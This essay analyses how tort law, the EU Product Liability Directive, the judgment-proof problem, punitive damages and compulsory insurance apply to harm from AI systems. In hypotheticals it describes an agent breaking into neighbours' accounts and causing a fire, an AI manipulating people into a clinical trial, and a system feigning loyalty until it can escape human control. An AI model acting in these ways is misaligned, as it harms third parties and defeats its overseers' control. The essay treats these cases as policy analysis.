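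The doctrine would also help because victims may have trouble finding an expert who is willing to testify. Many of the people who understand advanced AI work for the developers, used to work for them, or depend on them for access to their models.

It is hardest to infer carelessness from a malfunction when the behavior really was unpredictable. Ramakrishnan says an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either failed to use a precaution that would have revealed the danger, or knew of the danger and released the model anyway. But it is also possible that no available test would have revealed the danger. If that is common, a malfunction is little evidence of how careful the developer was, and a jury that made the developer pay anyway would in effect be imposing strict liability.

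Rane would also put the burden on developers, for a different reason. People can usually guess what other people will do, because they share bodies, upbringings and common sense. They make the same guesses about an AI system that talks like a person, and are often wrong. The paradox in the paper's title is that ordinary people can't foresee the harm, while developers, who could foresee more of it by testing, have little incentive to test.

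In Rane's example, a self-driving Uber car that did not recognize jaywalking killed a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk. A human driver would never make that mistake, so the pedestrian had no reason to expect it, but the company could have found it through testing. Courts should therefore presume that AI behavior is less predictable than human behavior and that AI should not be used in decisions that could seriously hurt people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing detailed studies of how its system behaves, having independent testers try it on a representative range of real uses, and giving trustworthy outsiders the data and code. The system would also need a new review before anyone used it for a new purpose.

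This would stop a developer from using its own ignorance as an excuse. But the claim that AI systems do unexpected things is so general that it makes almost any harm foreseeable. If courts accepted that claim as enough, foreseeability would no longer separate the harms a developer should pay for from those it shouldn't. Courts would have to rely on the rebuttals to separate them, and the rebuttals amount to a list of tests to run before release. Rane wants regulators to require such tests so that courts can later use the results to decide who was responsible.

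The proposal also assumes that disclosure will protect a company. Rane expects a developer to publish its car's problems with pedestrians because doing so makes accidents more foreseeable to others and the developer less responsible. But in an ordinary negligence case, a document showing that the company knew of the danger would help the victim. The incentive works only if courts or legislators change the law to reward disclosure. Publishing a report also doesn't make pedestrians safer if they have never read it.

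### Defective products

Elena could instead argue that the agent was defective. American courts have not settled whether software is a product for this purpose, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that a Character.AI chatbot was one. Courts also use different tests for a defective design, and some ask whether the product was as safe as consumers would expect. The agent's unpredictability helps Elena under this test, because people who buy an agent to manage their electricity don't expect it to break into their neighbors' accounts. It doesn't matter under this test whether the developer could have known that it would.

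But Elena isn't the consumer, and courts have sometimes rejected other victims' claims based on the buyer's expectations. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against the maker of the fertilizer in the bomb because the fertilizer was as safe as a farmer would expect.

Other courts weigh the risks of a design against its benefits, and usually ask whether a safer design was feasible. Elena then faces the same problem she had with negligence. Ramakrishnan adds that the question doesn't suit AI models well, because developers discover a model's behavior through training instead of designing it. If the failure was that nobody tested the agent enough, asking about "an alternative design" will confuse the jury.

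Product liability also applies only to what a company sells or distributes. It wouldn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during the developer's own tests, or harm caused by someone who stole a model.

### The European rules

If the fire happened in the European Union, Elena could rely on the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. Software counts as a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Elena wouldn't have to prove carelessness. She could claim for her burns and her apartment, but not for ovens she used only for work.

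She would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) examined how hard this is under fault-based and defect-based rules, using invented accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. In each case the victim had no contract with the company and no insurance. They also asked what an expert could do in the best case for the victim, where the company willingly hands over its documents, training data and logs.

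Even then, Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect the expert to have great difficulty. AI systems learn statistical associations, not causes, so the records may not show why a robot did what it did. The training data may not have included situations like the accident, or the system may have fitted its data too closely. In either case, a tiny change in the robot's input can produce a completely different action, even if the system stopped learning before its release. They conclude that the law should make it easier for victims to prove their case.

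The directive does this in several ways:

- If Elena shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
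- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, Elena only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The developer can rebut all of these presumptions. They help Elena a great deal when a system is hard to explain, but less when nobody has seen the damage before, since such damage isn't typical of anything. Because of the presumption about safety rules, rules set in advance can also make liability work better. If a regulator had required agents to stay out of systems they have no permission to use, Elena's lawsuit would have been easier to win.

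The developer also has a defense that bears directly on the argument from unpredictability, called the *development risk defense*. The developer doesn't have to pay if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, either when it released the product or while it still controlled the product, for example through updates. The court considers the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the company itself knew.

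Courts can interpret the defense narrowly. In 2001 an English judge considered the same defense in the EU's earlier directive, in a case about patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors at the time knew that some donated blood carried the virus but had no way to tell which bags. The judge rejected the defense because the danger was known. AI developers similarly know that agents sometimes commit break-ins but can't tell when one will. On this reasoning Elena would win, but a victim of an unknown kind of defect would lose, even though the directive imposes strict liability.

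Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that an expert group advised the EU in 2019 not to allow the defense for systems that keep learning after release. The directive keeps the defense but lets member states restrict it under certain conditions.

### Treating the agent as an employee

An employer pays for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Some scholars would apply this rule, called *vicarious liability*, to AI agents. Elena could then win without showing that the developer should have foreseen anything. The agent was doing its job when it tried to cut the electricity bill, although the developer would say that it was working for the office owner.

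Employers usually pay only if the employee did something legally wrong. The break-in was deliberate, and Ramakrishnan thinks courts could treat an agent that pursues goals as having intentions. But the agent didn't intend the fire. To hold the developer liable for an accident, a court would probably have to find the agent negligent. That would still depend on foreseeability, but the court would ask whether a reasonable AI agent, rather than a reasonable person, would have realized that 400 water heaters could overheat a transformer.

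Some scholars suggest comparing an AI system's accident rate with the rate for careful people doing the same work. This might work for driving, but no figures exist on how often careful building managers switch on the neighbors' water heaters. Ramakrishnan points out that the comparison can also become circular. If nearly all doctors use the same AI model to diagnose an illness, the model's error rate will be the profession's error rate, so the model can never fall below the standard.

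He also argues that under vicarious liability, courts would judge the model's conduct when they should judge the developer's. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat because its developer gave it a bad database. The model may have acted reasonably on the information it had, but the developer should still be liable for the database.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

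Elena's last option is the rule that people who carry out abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Even this rule requires foreseeability. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, an activity qualifies only if it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is uncommon. An agent that manages electricity bills would probably fail both tests.

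Even for a dangerous activity, strict liability traditionally covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In 1954 the highest court in Washington State rejected a strict liability claim by a mink farmer whose neighbor had been blasting. The noise and vibration had frightened the mother minks so much that they killed their young. The claim failed because people consider blasting dangerous for its flying rocks and shock waves, not because it frightens animals.

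Ramakrishnan sees further obstacles. Courts have mostly refused to apply the rule to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to users. Powerful models will also become harder to call uncommon as they spread. A legislature could remove all these limits and make developers pay for any harm their systems cause, foreseeable or not, but that would be a new law, not the existing law that Sacks and Bessent rely on.

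Ramakrishnan advises against such a law because developers receive only part of the benefit from their models. Suppose a user asks for code that is useful to honest programmers but could also help a hacker. A strictly liable developer would pay for the harm from hacking and gain little from the honest uses, so it would have its model refuse. A general subsidy for AI wouldn't change this, since the developer could collect the subsidy and still refuse. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances. He thinks legislators are unlikely to pass such a scheme and that running it would take much expertise.

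He prefers negligence because a court can count the benefits to everyone when it decides whether a release was reasonable. Negligence also applies whether a developer sells a model, gives it away, uses it internally or lets someone steal it. Despite these advantages, negligence poses a problem for anyone who thinks AI is unpredictable. A court needs an estimate of the risks to weigh them against the benefits, so negligence depends heavily on foresight.

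### Whether fear of lawsuits discourages research

Ramakrishnan's most serious objection to relying on liability is that lawsuits can make developers less willing to find out what their systems might do. A company that investigates a danger creates documents, which a victim's lawyer can use to show that the model caused the harm and that the company knew it might. Proof that the company knew can lead to punitive damages in addition to ordinary compensation. He draws on the history of lawsuits over toxic substances, where companies sometimes had good financial reasons not to test what they sold. Regulators require tests for many other dangerous products, but AI developers in the United States mostly face no such requirement.

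He doesn't measure how strong this effect is among AI companies, and some of his own evidence suggests it has limits. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them had reached that point. Tests can also protect a company, as OpenAI hoped they would in the Raine case. Lawsuits also reveal some information. Raine's estate alleges that OpenAI rushed the model to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers, and studies of the car industry have found that private lawsuits helped start recalls.

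Supporters of strict liability can reply that if the victim doesn't need to prove carelessness, learning about a danger doesn't make a company liable, and learning enough to prevent accidents saves it money. Ramakrishnan thinks this solves the problem only partly at most. Evidence of bad conduct would still expose the company to punitive damages and encourage juries to award more for pain and suffering. The victim would also still have to prove that the company's model caused the harm. Causation becomes the main issue left to dispute under strict liability, so evidence about it becomes more dangerous to the company.

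Suppose a company's agents have already done $40 million of damage, but the victims have only a 30% chance of tracing it to the company. A $1 million investigation would reveal the cause and let the company prevent another $10 million of damage, a net gain to society of $9 million. The company would save only $3 million in expected compensation for that future damage, because victims would have only a 30% chance of tracing it too. If the investigation also raised the chance of tracing the earlier damage from 30% to 80%, the company would expect to pay $20 million more for it. The company would therefore lose money by investigating, even under strict liability.

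Before a system's release, when there is no past damage to uncover, strict liability gives a company that can pay its debts a good reason to look for dangers and fix them. It gives the company much less reason to trace past harm or tell anyone else about it. It can even affect how a company releases a model. If people use the model through the company's servers, the logs may show who used it for a cyberattack, but if the company publishes the model for anyone to download, the victims may never find out which model the attacker used. Under negligence, the company would at least have to worry that a jury would consider the riskier release careless.

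Ramakrishnan suggests ways legislators could reduce the problem. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm and disclose it, or had not hired independent experts to investigate such risks. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable if the company had not hired such experts. He doubts these measures would be enough, so he would also require developers to investigate their risks under independent supervision. Legislators could pass this requirement without knowing what the investigations would find. Ramakrishnan would keep liability as well, because regulators may lack expertise or come under the industry's influence.

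## When the harm is larger than the developer can pay

A court can order a company to pay $10 billion in damages, but if the company has only $1 billion in assets and insurance, its victims will bear most of the loss. Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* when it can't pay all the damages it owes.

In Shavell's 1984 model, companies that can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care, because they can't lose more than they own. His 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, found that negligence works better than strict liability in dealing with this problem.

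### How much care a company takes when it can't pay

Shavell points out that an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can't lose more than its $100 million. For the same reason, it may also spend too little on running the plant safely.

Suppose a company's AI system could cause a $10 billion accident. As in the earlier example, spending x million dollars on care lowers the chance of the accident to p(x) = 0.1e^(−x). The right amount of care is $6.91 million, which leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident.

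Under strict liability, a company with y million dollars in assets, where y is less than 10,000, minimizes

x + 0.1e^(−x) · y

The company therefore spends ln(0.1y) on care, where y is its assets in millions of dollars. This reaches 6.91, the full level of care, only if the company owns at least $10 billion. If it owns $10 million or less, it spends nothing on care.

Under negligence, the company owes nothing if it has spent the $6.91 million. If it has spent less, it has to pay for any accident with everything it owns. Its best way of being careless is to spend ln(0.1y), as it would under strict liability, and it then expects to pay another $1 million in damages. Full care is cheaper if

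6.91 < ln(0.1y) + 1

which is true when y is more than 10,000/e, or about 3,680. A company therefore takes full care once it owns about $3.7 billion. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give the general equation for this threshold, which is always lower than the harm.

| Company's assets | Care under strict liability ($ million) | Chance of the accident | Care under negligence ($ million) | Chance of the accident |
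|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0 | 1 in 10 | 0 | 1 in 10 |
| $100 million | 2.30 | 1 in 100 | 2.30 | 1 in 100 |
| $1 billion | 4.61 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $5 billion | 6.21 | 1 in 5,000 | 6.91 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $10 billion | 6.91 | 1 in 10,000 | 6.91 | 1 in 10,000 |

The two rules differ for the company with $5 billion. Under negligence, it can avoid $1 million of expected damages by spending another $0.7 million on care. Under strict liability, the same spending would make an accident less likely, but the company would still have to pay if one happened.

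Shavell assumes that care takes effort and doesn't use up the company's money. In 1990 the economist T. Randolph Beard showed that a company may take too much care if it pays for safety out of the assets its victims could claim. As Miceli and Segerson explain, victims can't collect money already spent on safety, so the chance of an accident in effect gives the company a discount on that spending. This hardly matters for rare disasters, because if the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, the discount is a tenth of a cent on each dollar.

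### Whether the court knows how much care was enough

Negligence has this advantage only if the court knows that $6.91 million was the right amount to spend. If the court wrongly believes that nobody could have expected the system to do more than $100 million of harm, it will accept $2.30 million as enough. The company will spend that amount and owe nothing, leaving a 1 in 100 chance of a $10 billion accident. Under strict liability, any company with more than $100 million in assets would have spent more on precautions.

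A court can also demand too much. If it insisted on more than $7.91 million, no company, however rich, would comply, because spending $6.91 million and paying for any accident would be cheaper. Companies would then behave as they do under strict liability.

When developers can't pay for the harm, the argument that liability is better because it needs no prediction is weaker. Strict liability requires the court to predict less, but it works worse than negligence in these cases. Negligence requires the court to judge the risk, and the less predictable AI is, the more likely the court is to misjudge it.

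Ramakrishnan nevertheless counts the judgment-proof problem as a reason to prefer negligence for AI. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion has a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster if it has no safety program. The table shows the three programs the developer could choose and their costs in millions of dollars, calculated from his figures.

| Safety program | Price | Chance of disaster | Program plus expected harm | Program plus expected damages under strict liability |
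|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive program is by far the best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan says a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programs.

His figures support this for the advanced program. If courts accept that program as reasonable care, the developer can pay $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million that the basic program and expected damages would cost. But the comprehensive program costs $200 million. If courts required it, a developer that cared only about money would still choose the basic program and risk its $5 billion, even if the comprehensive program guaranteed that it would never owe anything. Courts would therefore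 reduce the risk more by accepting the advanced program, which would cut it in half.

Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that thorough testing might save the company from bankruptcy. They can't say this under strict liability, because testing is no defense, and he worries that business staff and programmers would then make more decisions without the lawyers.

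### Accidents that would have happened anyway

The advantage that Shavell found for negligence may not hold even if courts know the right level of care. In his model, a careless company pays for every accident. A company that takes full care still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident, so some of the careless company's accidents would have happened anyway. In real lawsuits, a company can often avoid paying for an accident that its carelessness didn't cause.

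Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, add this defense to the model. The careless company now pays only for the extra accidents, so it minimizes

x + [p(x) − p(x*)] · y

where x* is the right amount of care. Subtracting p(x*) · y doesn't change which x is cheapest, so the company takes the same care as under strict liability. Consider the company with $5 billion again. If it spends $6.21 million, it has a 2 in 10,000 chance of an accident, and half of those accidents would have happened even with full care. It therefore expects to pay $0.5 million in damages instead of $1 million, and its total cost is $6.71 million. That is less than the $6.91 million that full care would cost, so it stays careless.

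The same is true of every company that owns less than $10 billion. The threshold for full care rises from $3.7 billion back to $10 billion, and negligence loses its advantage. If a company also pays for safety out of the assets its victims could claim, it can take slightly less care under negligence than under strict liability.

In the model, courts can tell which accidents were caused by carelessness. When an AI system causes an accident, often nobody will know whether another month of testing would have prevented it. If the victims have to prove that it would have, the company may escape liability even when its carelessness was to blame. Some American courts instead presume that carelessness caused the accident if the missing precaution should have prevented accidents of that type. This presumption restores some of the advantage of a negligence rule.

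Negligence also keeps its advantage for precautions that limit the damage from an accident rather than prevent it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI agent will get out of control and do $10 billion of harm, and that a $20 million shutdown system would reduce the harm to $1 billion. The developer has $2.5 billion in assets.

- Under strict liability, the developer expects to lose $25 million without the shutdown system, which is 1% of its assets. With the system, it would spend $20 million and expect to pay $10 million in damages, so it doesn't buy it.
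- Under negligence, if courts regard the system as reasonable care, the developer can spend $20 million and owe nothing. That is cheaper than losing $25 million, so it buys the system.

The second result holds even if a careless developer has to pay only for the extra $9 billion of harm, since that would still take everything it owns. The first result is strange because the developer could pay for the smaller accident in full, but it still won't pay to make the accident smaller.

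This example also illustrates the main point of Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's article, that being unable to pay is different from being unlikely to be sued. A developer that could pay for all the harm but expected victims to sue only half the time would buy the shutdown system even under strict liability, because the system would reduce the developer's expected damages from $50 million to $5 million.

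### Keeping assets away from victims

Companies have some control over how much they have to lose. Miceli and Segerson cite a 1990 article by Ringleb and Wiggins to show that firms may be able to organize themselves to shield their assets from liability.

For instance, a company with $10 billion in assets could put its dangerous AI system in a separate subsidiary with only $100 million in assets. If victims could sue only the subsidiary, strict liability would lead the company to spend $2.30 million on care instead of $6.91 million. The chance of the $10 billion accident would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the company would save $4.6 million in care and expected damages.

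Courts sometimes make the owner of such a subsidiary pay, which lawyers call *piercing the corporate veil*. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan describe another way to avoid paying, in which a company sells everything it owns and gives the proceeds to its shareholders. Most American states keep the former shareholders liable only briefly, which doesn't help victims who discover the harm years later.

Small AI companies may have too little money to pay for the harm they cause. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) calls AI legal services a classic case of this "judgment-proof problem", because early-stage companies with little money often provide them. A human lawyer who misunderstands a deadline usually harms a few clients, but software can repeat the mistake for everyone who uses it. If a startup with $5 million gives 2,000 tenants the wrong deadline and each loses $10,000, the startup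 owes $20 million.

Those tenants might not even sue. People who use an AI service because they can't afford a lawyer will struggle to pay for a lawsuit against it. Miceli and Segerson show that suing a company isn't worthwhile if its assets are no larger than both sides' combined legal costs, because the company will spend its money on its own defense first. In their model, such a company takes no care to prevent harm.

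### What AI companies could pay

The largest developers have far more money than a legal startup. As Ramakrishnan notes, a handful of AI companies and their cloud computing partners are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of systems. They could presumably pay for most ordinary accidents.

A developer can't pay accident victims with money it has already spent on training a model. If the developer went bankrupt, victims whose claims insurance didn't cover would also have to share what was left with other creditors, such as suppliers whose contracts it had broken.

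An AI company's value also depends largely on the expectation that people will keep buying its services. If one of its models caused a disaster, customers might leave and governments might shut the model down, so the company could lose much of its value when victims needed compensation.

No developer could pay for the harm from a catastrophe. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance policy. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, they would total $10 trillion. Courts might not survive an even worse disaster, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

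Victims may also be unable to collect from a developer that can pay. Weil notes that a judgment can be difficult to enforce against a foreign company with few assets in the country where the harm occurred. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments.

Shavell discusses several remedies for the judgment-proof problem, each with drawbacks. One is to require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they take part in a dangerous activity, but this shuts out some companies that should be allowed in. His example is a chemical plant that could do up to several million dollars of damage but is so unlikely to have an accident that the expected damage is only about $100,000. A company willing to pay $100,000 should be able to run the plant, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets might shut it out. For AI, a minimum large enough to cover a catastrophe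 would amount to a ban, because no developer could meet it.

Courts could also make a developer's richer partners pay for harm the developer causes. Several leading AI developers work closely with cloud computing companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Shavell says this helps to reduce the risk if the richer company can control what the developer does. Victims could then collect more money, but still less than $10 trillion.

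The threat of prison gives executives something to lose besides the company's money, though criminal punishment is expensive for society. A government could also make companies buy insurance, which adds the insurer's money to the company's but creates other problems. Safety regulation doesn't depend on the company's assets, but it still lets some companies take risks that aren't worth taking.

### Punitive damages for a disaster that didn't happen

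Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the risk of a catastrophe, so that developers pay for that risk before the catastrophe happens.

In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some of them become seriously ill and sue. The company can pay for their injuries, but the case also shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goal, which could have led to much greater harm. Weil would therefore make the company pay for the catastrophic risk as well as the injuries.

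Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, and almost none of it would normally affect the developer's decisions. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a smaller accident, which the developer could pay for and which would reveal the danger. The court can work out the award by dividing the expected harm by the chance of the smaller accident:

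$10 million ÷ 1/1,000 = $10 billion

Before releasing the system, the developer would then expect to pay $10 million in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. It would have good reason to spend money on reducing that risk, and it wouldn't release the system unless the benefits were worth it. This wouldn't require a regulator to approve the system.

Weil's ingenious idea answers the objection that nobody can sue after the worst disasters. But the award is still $10 billion, so a developer with $1 billion would expect to pay only $1 million in punitive damages instead of $10 million. The proposal makes the judgment-proof problem 1,000 times smaller in this example, but many developers still couldn't pay the full award.

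The award also has to be larger if smaller accidents are rarer. Weil says that if there are 1,000 of them for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount that could be insured. If there are only 10, the award in the example above would have to be $1 trillion, and Weil accepts that punitive damages probably won't give developers enough reason to reduce the most extreme risks.

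This gives developers a bad incentive. Suppose a developer with $10 billion makes warning accidents ten times rarer without making the catastrophe any less likely. The correct award rises to $100 billion, but the developer can still pay only $10 billion, so its expected punitive damages fall from $10 million to $1 million. It might make the accidents rarer by training its system to avoid small, visible misbehavior. It could also hide small accidents, or settle them quietly before a court learned what they revealed.

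The most dangerous systems might give the fewest warnings. Weil himself says that a system more aware of its situation than the one in the clinical trial might pretend to be loyal until it had a chance to escape human control. Its developer would never pay punitive damages, because there would be no small accident to punish it for. If warning accidents are unlikely, Weil says, governments may need to consider approving AI systems in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

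American law may not allow such large awards either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the patients in the clinical trial received $50 million in compensation, a $10 billion punitive award would be 200 times that amount.

Finally, the jury has to estimate the chance of the catastrophe, how much harm it would do, and how likely the smaller accident was. If the jury puts the chance of the catastrophe at one in 10 million instead of one in a million, the award falls from $10 billion to $1 billion. Weil acknowledges that courts will need better methods for making these estimates and wants safety researchers to develop them.

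Weil objected to approval in advance because an agency would have to make these same disputed estimates, while liability would not require them. A court can avoid them when it awards ordinary damages, since it can count the injuries. But to set punitive damages for a catastrophe that never happened, it has to rely on the same estimates as the agency.

Courts would have some advantages, since they would only need to estimate the risk for systems that had already hurt someone and would have evidence from the accident. The clinical trial, for instance, would show that deception was a real possibility for that system. But an agency could use the same evidence to reconsider the system's license. An agency might also manage with a rougher estimate, because it only has to decide whether the risk is too high, while every mistake in a court's estimate changes the size of the award.

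### Research into ordinary and extreme risks

Economists have also studied whether making companies pay extra for ordinary accidents can protect the public from extreme ones. Chen and Hua's *Product Safety in the Age of AI* models products such as self-driving vehicles, which can cause ordinary losses but might also cause harm too large for full liability to be practical. In the model, the company decides how autonomous to make the product and how much to invest in safety research.

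They find that charging a company more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can benefit society, because it discourages the company from giving its product too much autonomy. A well-designed liability rule can also lead to the right amount of research if that research reduces the AI's risks in general, but not if it is aimed specifically at the extreme risk.

Suppose a company's vehicles cause $20 million of ordinary harm a year, and a small chance of a disaster adds another $20 million a year in expected harm. The company pays for the ordinary harm but would pay almost nothing toward the disaster.

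- Research that halves both risks is worth $20 million a year to society but saves the company only $10 million. If courts make the company pay double for ordinary harm, it saves $20 million, so it has the right incentive to do the research.
- Research that halves only the risk of disaster is worth $10 million a year to society but saves the company almost nothing. Making the company pay double for ordinary harm doesn't help, because the research wouldn't prevent any.

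In the version published in *The Economic Journal* in 2026, Chen and Hua conclude that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better than liability in the second case. They don't claim it always will, and a regulator who badly misjudged the risk could presumably do worse.

The punitive damages Weil proposes are more precise than charging double for every accident, because they depend on the size of the catastrophic risk. If research made a catastrophe half as likely, the award after a warning accident should be half as large, so the company would gain from doing the research. But this incentive works only if a warning accident happens, the company can pay the award, and the court recognizes that the research reduced the risk. A regulator would also have to judge whether the research reduced the risk, but could do so before any accident and whether or not the company could pay damages.

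## Insurance and compulsory cover as a repair

If an AI developer can't pay for a $10 billion accident, an insurer might. Developers have little reason to buy that much insurance, since the premiums would cover damages they could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. Legislators can require them to buy it anyway, as most countries do with drivers. The insurer would demand precautions before selling the policy, base the premium on the risk, and pay the victims if an accident happened.

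### How a premium affects care

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person expects to lose $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of coverage, the premium alone is $5,000. If the insurer can see how careful the person is and sets the premium accordingly, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves the person $500 instead of $100.

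The same thing happens to the company in the earlier example, which has $1 billion and an AI system that could cause a $10 billion accident. Suppose the law requires it to have $10 billion available for victims, including its own assets, so it must buy about $9 billion of coverage. In the table, the premium is assumed to equal the insurer's expected payout, as in Shavell.

| Arrangement | Care ($ million) | Chance of the accident | Premium ($ million) |
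|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 4.61 | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| $9 billion of coverage, insurer can observe care | 6.91 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 |
| $9 billion of coverage, insurer can't observe care | 4.60 | 1 in 990 | 9.1 |
| $10 billion of coverage, insurer can't observe care | 0 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |

An insurer that can observe how much the company spends on care charges a premium of $9 million if it spends $4.61 million, but only $0.9 million if it spends $6.91 million. Spending the extra $2.3 million lowers the premium by $8.1 million, so the company is as careful as one that owns $10 billion. Moving the system into a subsidiary with few assets wouldn't help the company, because the subsidiary would need insurance too.

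If the insurer can't observe care, being careful doesn't lower the premium. The company takes slightly less care than it would without insurance, because it has already spent $9.1 million on the premium and so has less to lose in an accident. If the policy pays for all the harm, the company has nothing to lose and takes no care. Economists call this effect of insurance *moral hazard*.

Even then, compulsory insurance affects whether the company releases the system. Without insurance, the company expects to pay $5.6 million for care and damages, so it would release a system that earns $7.5 million. With $9 billion of coverage from an insurer that can't observe how careful the company is, it expects to pay about $14.7 million and wouldn't release that system. But it also wouldn't release a system that earns $10 million, which would be worth having if the company took proper care.

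### Insurance or minimum assets

Requiring a minimum amount of assets, as mentioned earlier, would be simpler than requiring insurance. But Shavell finds that if insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset requirement, because it makes people careful and lets those who can afford the premium but couldn't pay for the harm take part in the activity. If insurers can't observe care, either rule may be better, as he shows with two examples (given here in thousands of dollars).

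In the first example, an activity has a 10% chance of doing $100,000 of harm however careful people are. Some people gain $5,000 from it and others $15,000, so only the second group should take part. A rule requiring $50,000 in assets keeps out the first group, but also everyone in the second group who owns less than that. If people instead have to be able to pay the full $100,000, insurance costs them at most $10,000. Anyone with $10,000 can then take part, and only those who gain $15,000 will want to.

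In the second example, people can spend $2,490 on care to lower the chance of harm from 15% to 10%. Care reduces expected losses by $2,500 for someone with $50,000 at stake, who therefore takes it, but by only $1,000 for someone with $20,000, who doesn't. A $50,000 asset requirement admits only the careful people. An insurance requirement has to exceed about $86,700 to keep the careless people out, and at that level the richer people have to buy insurance too. After paying the premium, they have about $46,300 to lose, so care saves them only $2,320 and they stop taking it. Shavell picked numbers for which a small premium is enough to change their decision, so the example shows only that compulsory insurance can have this effect.

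He thinks the case for full compulsory coverage is stronger for companies. A company can borrow against its future profits to pay a premium, so the requirement shouldn't stop it from doing worthwhile business. But he still makes this conditional on insurers being able to observe how much care the company takes. He also thinks such requirements tend to be undesirable if the victims are the company's own customers, because customers who know the risk will pay less for a dangerous product. AI customers often don't know the risk, and people like Elena, the baker in the earlier example, aren't customers.

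### Evidence from underground fuel tanks

Gas stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can corrode and leak into drinking water. In the late 1980s, the US government began requiring tank owners to show that they could pay for leaks, usually with at least $1 million of coverage. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged every owner the same price, however old or rusty the tanks were. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its gasoline tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its own, and owners there had to buy private insurance, which was priced higher for riskier tanks.

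Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that after Michigan ended its fund, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to neighboring states that kept theirs. This avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. Private insurers had given owners a financial reason to close or replace bad tanks before they leaked.

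This is good evidence, because owners couldn't easily choose between the two systems. Where a state fund existed, careful and careless owners alike preferred it, since taxpayers bore the cost. The difference is therefore unlikely to come from safer owners choosing private insurance. But Yin and colleagues compared risk-priced with flat-priced insurance, and didn't compare compulsory insurance with no insurance or with regulation. Federal rules also required leak detection and corrosion protection in all these states.

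Fuel tanks are unusually easy to insure. The causes of leaks are well known, an insurer can find out a tank's age and material, and a double wall reduces the corrosion risk to almost nothing. An owner who hid a suspected leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day. AI agents that do routine work could become somewhat similar, if insurers can learn which model a business uses, how often that model cheats in tests and what it has permission to do. Many of these businesses, like many gas stations, would also be too small to pay for serious harm. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that fines after a leak don't give tank owners enough incentive to prevent one, because small firms can go bankrupt.

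The risk that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe is very different, because nobody has thousands of earlier models of the same design to compare the new one with, or knows of a precaution as reliable as a double-walled tank.

Insurance doesn't always make people safer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance. In another study Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. Both results fit Shavell's theory that insurance helps when the insurer can see what its customers do.

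### What insurers do when they can't predict

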